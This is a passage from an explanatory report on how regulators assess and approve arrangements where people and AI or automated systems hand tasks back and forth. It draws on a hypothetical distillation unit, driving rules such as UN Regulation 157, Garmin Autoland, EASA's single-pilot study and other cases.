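The distillation unit could have a similar plan for retraining the AI system on new plant data. Each version would have to keep within the same setpoint limits, give the same minute's warning before returning a task and pass the same tests. Accuracy tests alone would not be enough for a joint team, because a retrained version may also return tasks later than operators expect. The plan should therefore include a short simulator trial with several crews. The plan should not cover changes to how the AI system hands over tasks.

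The company should compare each new version with both the previous version and the one the authority approved. If the plan allowed each update to cut the warning time by up to 10% from the previous version, five updates could shorten a one-minute warning to about 35 seconds without breaking the rule. US law includes a safeguard of this kind. When a manufacturer claims that a new device is equivalent to one with a change control plan, it must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

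In maintenance for extended operations (ETOPS), the FAA expects airlines to avoid doing the same work on both engines during one visit, because one mechanic's mistake could disable both. A plant should likewise avoid updating the AI system and the alarms meant to catch its errors in the same week.

### New operators and fading skills

Airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators must regularly show that they are still competent. Under European rules, pilots take an operator proficiency check every six months as part of a normal crew, covering normal, abnormal and emergency procedures. US reactor operators take an operating test every year.

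A check for the distillation unit should include the version of the AI system then in service. The examiner could have the system hand back control of the heating at an awkward moment, rank alarms in a plausible but wrong order, or stop responding, and then watch the operator run the column by hand. A plant could set the interval between checks by comparing operators who last had manual control one, three and six months earlier. If those with a three-month gap perform clearly worse than those with a one-month gap, an annual check would be too late.

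Every operator should take part, including reluctant ones. Airlines follow the same principle with the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that can supply electricity if an engine fails. On aircraft that need this backup for extended operations (ETOPS), the FAA requires airlines to sample in-flight starts across the fleet instead of repeatedly testing the same few aircraft. If fewer than 95% of starts succeed over 12 months, the airline should investigate.

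The team's approval does not need to be renewed when a new operator completes the usual training and passes a check with the AI system. Gradual turnover is harder, because the original test results may have depended on people who had run the column before the AI system arrived. A reasonable threshold would be when fewer than half of the operators have that experience. The company should then repeat the simulator tests with the newer operators, even if each has passed individually.

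### Informal changes in who does what

People also change the division of work without telling anyone. The sociologist Scott Snook called this practical drift in *Friendly Fire* (2000), his study of how US fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Units had gradually adapted the official procedures to suit their own work, and each change seemed sensible locally. On the distillation unit, the rules might require the AI system to hand control of the heating back to the operators before every feed change. Operators may notice that the system handles small changes well and begin to leave it in control. After a year, new operators might learn this as the rule.

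Risk can rise even if nothing goes wrong. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives an example in which machine learning helps to steer a taxiing aircraft. A safeguard disengages the system if the aircraft strays too far from its path. Suppose that, in service, the safeguard allows a larger deviation than the design specified. The paper recommends that failures still be counted against the original requirement. At first the aircraft's overall risk grade stays the same, although a finer measure shows the risk increasing. A later update puts the risk above its target, though there may have been no visible effect on safety.

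The distillation unit's log of task holders makes this kind of check fairly easy. Software can compare the log with the approved modes each week and report, for example, that the AI system kept control of the heating during 14 feed changes. The managers should then ask the operators why. If the new practice is better, the company can test it and apply for approval.

The company can use such findings by continuously updating its safety case. DNV recommends updating the evidence regularly as well as monitoring in real time. On the distillation unit, the company could link the claim about how quickly operators accept tasks directly to the handover log, so that a run of slow acceptances would mark the claim as doubtful within days.

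In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes automating part of this work. Each safety claim becomes a machine-readable record containing a measured value, the test conditions and a code that ties it to one exact version of a model or dataset. Software combines the records and blocks any release that does not meet a preset policy. Zhao demonstrated this with a prototype for a language model that looks up documents before answering. On the distillation unit, a similar check could stop a new model from going live on the basis of its predecessor's test results.

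Such a gate can confirm that a test exists and that its result is high enough, but deciding whether it was the right test still takes judgement, especially for claims about people. Someone with the authority to stop the operation should therefore review those claims, at least whenever monitoring marks one as doubtful.

### When to reassess the whole team

A whole-team reassessment means revisiting the hazard analysis and repeating the simulator tests with operators and the AI system together. It is expensive, so the approval should state which changes require it. The following division of changes seems reasonable for the distillation unit.

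| Change | Smaller check | Reassess the whole team |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Retraining within an authorised change plan | A different kind of model, or any change in how it offers, accepts or returns tasks |
| Tasks | A correction to wording that leaves the task the same | A new exchangeable task or mode |
| People | One trained operator replaces another | Fewer operators per shift, or less than half with experience of running the column without the AI system |
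| Skills | One operator fails a check and retrains | Several operators fail in the same way |
| Equipment | A like-for-like gauge | A new display, alarm system or fallback that affects handovers |
| Operating conditions | A feed within the approved range | A feed or operating range that the tests did not cover |
| Practice | An isolated departure from the approved modes | A regular departure, even if nothing has gone wrong |
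| Events | An explained fault that the unit contained as planned | An accident or near miss that the hazard analysis did not foresee |

A change to a language-model agent's standing instructions or tools should count as a change to the AI system. If the supplier updates the model without notice, the unit should return to shadow running until the company knows what has changed.

Several smaller changes can add up to a large one, so the approval should also have an expiry date. The ten years that ONR allows between periodic reviews would be too long for this unit. At four model updates a year, the AI system could be updated 40 times in that period, and most of the original operators might have left. A reassessment every two years would be a cautious starting point, and the authority could lengthen the interval if successive reassessments found little that the company's own monitoring had missed.

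## Where have shared roles been approved or refused?

Regulators have ruled on several jobs that people and machines share. Most approvals cover conventional automation, and nearly all permit only handovers that designers defined in advance. Road vehicles have the most detailed rules, because regulators had to specify how a self-driving car may return control to its driver.

### Automated lane keeping

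The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without driver input. They may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, and a version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation.

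The entire driving task changes hands at once. The driver must switch the system on deliberately, and it may start only if the driver is belted in and available, the road and weather are suitable, and a device that records exchanges between the system and the driver is working. When the system needs the driver back, it issues a "transition demand":

- If the reason is foreseeable, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver does not respond. If the reason is unexpected, such as roadworks, the demand must come as soon as the system detects it.
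- The car gives a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and suspends anything unrelated to driving on its screens. Within four seconds, the warning must become stronger.
- The system keeps driving while it waits. If the driver has not responded after at least ten seconds, it brings the car to a standstill and turns on the hazard lights.

A driver can accept control by taking hold of the steering wheel, but the system must also confirm that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road. These checks are better evidence of a successful handover than a button press, though a driver can look at the road without understanding the traffic.

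At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in those ten seconds, and needs another 160 metres to stop at the regulation's target deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². At 60 km/h, the total is about 200 metres. Systems that operate above 60 km/h must therefore be able to change lanes during this manoeuvre, which may allow them to stop on the hard shoulder.

The system must also monitor whether the driver is available, using at least two signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movements. If a driver faints just after the system has detected both, it may count the driver as available for another 30 seconds. It may then give a warning for up to 15 seconds before it issues a transition demand and waits at least ten more seconds. The car could therefore travel for 55 seconds, about two kilometres at 130 km/h, with nobody able to take over.

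The ten-second delay is acceptable only because the system has to handle every situation in the meantime, including its own failures. It is a fixed allowance for human response, like the four seconds in the Boeing 737 MAX assessment, but here a slow response normally leads to a controlled stop. After a severe failure, however, the system may begin to stop immediately but may no longer be able to meet the regulation's requirements.

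The regulation also rules out most intermediate arrangements. When the system switches off, the car may not automatically start another function that keeps steering or controlling the speed, although it may gradually reduce its steering support. Drivers therefore should not have to work out which tasks have been handed back to them. They can normally override the system, but it may suppress an input that would cause an imminent collision, and it may delay switching off until an emergency manoeuvre is over.

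These rules apply to both conventional software and machine learning. The manufacturer submits its safety analysis and design documents to a technical service, which examines them and tests the car on a track and on public roads. A national authority then decides whether to grant approval.

### The first approvals and their withdrawal from sale

In December 2021, the German Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) granted the first approval under the regulation to Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot (Autovista24, *Mercedes-Benz gains type approval for L3 autonomous system*, 2021). Three years later, the KBA raised the approved top speed from 60 to 95 km/h. TÜV Rheinland carried out the tests as the technical service (TÜV Rheinland, *Mercedes-Benz receives approval for highly automated driving up to 95 km/h*, 2024). The faster version could operate only in daylight and good weather, in the right-hand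 lane and behind another vehicle.

BMW introduced a similar system in 2024, for use at up to 60 km/h. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reports that BMW planned to drop the system from the revised 7 Series in April 2026. BMW cited limited benefit to customers and low demand for the €6,000 option, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. Mercedes replaced Drive Pilot with supervised driver assistance in the revised US S-Class, but told WardsAuto that it was developing a new system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h).

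These were commercial decisions, so they do not show that the handovers were unsafe, but regulators now have fewer cars from which to learn how drivers respond after years of use.

Supervised assistance also steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. Under UN rules published on EUR-Lex, such systems never replace the driver, so the driver remains responsible. The FIA, the international motoring federation, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that people may mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving and pay less attention. A driver can therefore have a harder task in a car with less automation, because they have to supervise it without a break.

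The Swiss roads office, ASTRA, says that a system approved under Regulation 157 may operate only in countries the manufacturer named in its approval documents. Britain reviews each approval before listing a car as self-driving. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* says that the agency checks for evidence that the system can follow British traffic rules and that the manufacturer has validated it sufficiently in Great Britain.

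### Who is liable during a handover in Britain

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a new legal role, the "user-in-charge", for the person who may have to take over driving. While an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, this person generally cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives. If the car runs a red light, the regulator can take action against the company that obtained the authorisation. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

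The protection ends when the user takes control or the time allowed by a transition demand runs out. A user who ignores the demand then becomes legally responsible for the driving, even if the car is still moving and the user has not touched the wheel. The car must also be able to deal safely with a user who does not respond.

This rule is more precise about accountability than EASA's guidance, under which the person remains accountable even when the AI system has partial authority. It would also have partly protected the operator on the hypothetical distillation unit who received control of the heating twenty seconds before an alarm. But it works because a car has one driving task and one moment when responsibility passes. On a distillation unit, an operator might be responsible for the heating and the AI system for the level, and each task would affect the other.

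The Act is not fully in operation. The government plans to complete the scheme in the second half of 2027, so courts have not yet shown how they would apply the rule after an accident.

### The newer UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum voted for broader rules on automated driving systems. UN News expected them to enter into force in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). But under the official notice (United Nations, 2026), countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object to draft UN Regulation 185, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them object.

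The forum also adopted a parallel technical regulation for countries with different approval systems, including the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that those countries must still decide how to put it into national law.

The new rules cover cars that need a person as fallback and cars that do not. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by a vehicle security company, says the first kind must check that the "fallback user" is ready before handing over control. If the user is absent or does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe state.

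The bigger change is in the evidence manufacturers must provide. They must have an audited safety management system and submit a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). They must also report certain events after the cars go on sale. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) records a statement by a co-chair of the drafting group that the rules rely more on these measures than on strict pass/fail tests.

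This approach would suit a joint team better than a fixed list of tests, but it leaves more to the assessor's judgement. The drafters were still deciding how much guidance to give. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in April 2026 that test participants should represent the system's likely users, not just engineers, and encouraged manufacturers to justify the number of participants with calculations. Another proposal, on testing the response when a fallback is needed, removed references to the number of users and to statistical methods. That could make it easier for a manufacturer to claim a reliable handover after testing only a few people.

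The drafters also postponed some of the questions most relevant to joint teams. The first version does not cover remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere helps the car with a difficult situation. The drafters also put off improving the rules for switching from self-driving to driver assistance, when the driver would again become responsible for the whole task while the car continued to do part of it.

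China's mandatory standard, published in July 2026, similarly requires a car to reach a minimum-risk condition if the fallback user fails to take over. GlobalAutoRegs gives the start date for new models as July 2027.

### An aircraft that lands itself

Garmin's Autoland takes over an aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself if it detects that the pilot is unresponsive. It chooses an airport based on factors such as weather, fuel, terrain and runway length. It then reports its actions to air traffic control, lands, stops and shuts down the engine. A pilot who recovers can take back control by disconnecting the autopilot.

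The FAA first approved Autoland in 2020, on the Piper M600, a single-engine aircraft that one pilot can fly. Autoland follows rules its engineers wrote, so it did not raise the questions about training data that a learned model would. The FAA assessed it as part of the aircraft's design, using evidence that included flight tests. The safety comparison was also unusually favourable, because the alternative would often be an aircraft that nobody on board could land.

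Autoland's first complete use in a real emergency was in December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air 200 carrying two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure on its way to an airport near Denver. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, Autoland started automatically because of the cabin altitude. The pilots had put on their oxygen masks and were still able to fly, but they left the system on because of cloud, icing, mountains and uncertainty about the fault. The aircraft landed safely.

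Autoland had meanwhile broadcast a radio message that the pilot was incapacitated, so controllers were misinformed about who was available. The operator also said the pilots had to either let the system do the whole job or switch it off, so they could not handle the radio themselves while it landed the aircraft. Handing over the whole task is easier to certify than a flexible division of work, but here it gave two capable pilots fewer ways to help.

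This is one event, and the explanation of the pilots' decision comes from their employer. The event still supports testing Autoland with a conscious crew as well as an unresponsive one.

### One pilot in the cockpit

European regulators have been much less willing to let automation replace the second pilot on airline flights. EASA commissioned a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study two proposals. Under the first, one pilot would be alone at the controls during the cruise while the other rested. Under the second, the aircraft would have only one pilot for the whole flight.

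The study, published in 2025, concluded that the available evidence could not sufficiently show that flying with one pilot at the controls in the cruise would be as safe as current two-pilot operation. It identified several problems:

- If the pilot at the controls became ill or fell asleep, it might take time for anyone to notice.
- A resting pilot who woke to deal with an emergency would be slow and confused at first, an effect called sleep inertia.
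- A pilot alone would have nobody to check their actions or share a sudden increase in work.
- Even an ordinary visit to the toilet would leave the controls unattended.

Flying with one pilot throughout would make most of these problems worse, because the pilot would have no colleague to wake. EASA has since turned to research on more advanced "smart" cockpits, and European airliners still fly with two pilots at the controls for most of the flight.

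It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on those making the proposal, as in nuclear control-room validation. However, the study's failure to show equal safety does not prove greater danger, and the study was not a decision on an application for a particular aircraft.

Regulators allow an ordinary driver to stop watching the road but doubt whether a professional pilot can safely rest nearby. The main difference is what happens if the person does not respond. A car can usually stop within about twenty seconds of alerting the driver, but an airliner over the ocean may have to keep flying for hours, and its automation would have to deal with whatever happened in that time.

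### The distillation column in Japan

ENEOS Materials' plant at Yokkaichi is the clearest case of machine learning controlling a hazardous process. It controls either both of the column's valves or neither, and operators use a single switch to change between the two arrangements.

The evidence came from the simulator and the trials on the plant. Yokogawa, the supplier, claims that the system also kept working after planned maintenance changed conditions there, and that it used about 40% less steam than manual control. The saving is evidence of efficiency more than of safety. Comparing how often the column approached its limits under each form of control would be a better test of safety.

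The companies present the formal adoption in 2023 as the plant owner's decision. They have not described an independent assessment of how well operators and the AI system work together, so the case is not a precedent for certifying a joint team. Under Japan's High Pressure Gas Safety Act, a plant generally needs a prefectural governor's permission to make significant changes to its equipment or production method. Software that moves existing valves within their usual range may not count as a significant change.

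The plant's separate alarms and interlocks also reduced the need for outside approval of the AI, because an assessor could treat the AI as untrusted and check that these safeguards would contain its worst mistake. This check does not establish whether operators would notice a smaller mistake that stayed within the limits but made the column harder to control.

### AI outside the nuclear control room

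US nuclear plants have introduced AI mainly in office work. The American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) describes Diablo Canyon in California working with the company Atomic Canyon on systems to sort through millions of documents for licensing plans. Plants also use machine learning to sort staff fault reports. Licensed operators still decide how to control the reactor.

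Such tools do not usually need separate approval. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a plant can make many changes without first asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission if the changes meet criteria such as causing no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident. A program that finds old maintenance records would rarely bear on those criteria. One that ranks control-room alarms could change what an operator does in an emergency, so it would need much closer examination.

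Even a tool that sorts fault reports can affect safety. If it gives a leaking cooling valve a low priority, the repair may wait, even though a person makes every decision in the control room. The plant should therefore check a sample of the reports the tool ranked low, as well as those it flagged.

Regulators have begun to practise for more ambitious uses of AI. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international exercise in which participants created a use case and a mock safety case for AI that monitors a nuclear plant in real time. The exercise may help regulators agree on what evidence to request, but nobody received permission to operate such a system.

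### Ships with a captain on shore

Remote operation of ships appears to allow more flexible sharing. The Belgian company Seafar steers inland barges from control centres on shore, with permission from waterway authorities. A captain on shore can take over navigation from the crew and give it back, so responsibility can move during a voyage. While the shore captain is steering, people on board may still handle mooring, maintenance or emergencies.

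However, these handovers are mostly between people. The shore captain uses cameras, radar and conventional steering automation, so an authority can apply existing rules on qualifications and command. The authority must also consider delays and lost connections, which can leave a capable captain unable to act. Approval for a remote captain is evidence that an operation can change who steers, but not that an AI system can decide when to offer or accept control.

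The crew of the Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland* comes closer to sharing work with an autonomous system. The ship entered commercial service in 2022 with a crew aboard, and its owner planned to reduce the crew's role gradually. Changing the division of work in stages over years is different from letting the crew and the system freely exchange several tasks during one trip.

The International Maritime Organization's draft rules for autonomous ships allow several modes of operation. They require a human master to be responsible in every mode, though the master need not always be on board. Defining the modes would limit the combinations of people and AI that an authority had to assess. Under the organization's timetable, the rules would become mandatory no earlier than 2032.

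### How open-ended are the approved arrangements?

The cases differ most in what can change hands and what happens if the person does not respond.

| Case | What can change hands | Outside decision | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated lane keeping | All driving on suitable roads | National approval under UN Regulation 157 | Rules in force; BMW and Mercedes have stepped back |
| Newer UN driving rules | All driving, where the car needs a fallback user | UN forum voted in favour | Regulation 185 open to objections |
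| Garmin Autoland | The rest of the flight, in an emergency | FAA approval with the aircraft | In service |
| One pilot in the cruise | The resting pilot's duties | EASA study found equal safety not shown | Not permitted for European airlines |
| ENEOS column | Two valves together | No published approval of the human-AI team | In use, according to the companies |
| AI in US nuclear offices | Sorting and searching documents | Usually none specific to the AI | In use, with operators controlling the reactor |
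| Remote barges | Navigation, between crew and shore captain | Permission from waterway authorities | In use on some routes |

Each machine that took over a physical task had protection that did not depend on a quick human response. The car can stop, Autoland can finish the flight, and the plant has separate interlocks. The one-pilot proposal had no equivalent for a long flight. This suggests that regulators accept a handover more readily when a missed response has a tolerable outcome, even if nobody can predict exactly how people will behave.

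Germany may be a counterexample to the idea that only whole tasks pass between people and machines. Driverless vehicles there are allowed to operate in individually approved areas, according to a parliamentary briefing from the Bundestag. German law also provides for a remote "technical supervisor". If a stopped van blocks the road, the vehicle can propose a way around it and the supervisor can approve the manoeuvre, but the vehicle still does the driving. The person and the machine share one decision, following a procedure that the law and the designers have already defined.

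Conventional airliners are a stronger counterexample. Pilots can fly by hand while the autothrottle controls speed, let the autopilot fly as well, or switch both off, and they can change the arrangement many times in one flight. EASA's example of an AI system that manages speed while a pilot controls attitude therefore resembles something regulators approved long ago. The FAA's rule for these systems, 14 CFR 25.1329, requires them to show their current mode clearly and to behave safely when pilots override or disconnect them.

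Even this familiar arrangement can fail. In 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a sea wall while landing at San Francisco, killing three people. The pilot flying thought the autothrottle would maintain the speed, but it had entered a mode in which it did not, so for a time nobody was controlling the speed. The displays in front of the two trained pilots showed the mode. The NTSB found that the crew had mismanaged the approach and that the complexity of the automation had contributed.

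Airliners therefore show that a regulator can approve several ways of dividing tasks and let the pilot switch between them. But engineers defined the autopilot's modes in advance, and it does not detect that a pilot is busy and offer to take on another task. EASA's first expected AI approvals would not have allowed this either. Dubois (2024), in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, reported that the agency's framework would allow certification of a Level 1 assistant in 2025. At that level, the person keeps full authority.

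No regulator appears to have approved an arrangement in which a person and a machine-learning system can pass several tasks back and forth and the AI system helps decide when. A company could come close by combining precedents: the choice of modes in airliners, the check that a driver is attentive in cars, and the separate interlocks in chemical plants. It would still need its own evidence that people keep track of who is doing what when the AI system also proposes changes.
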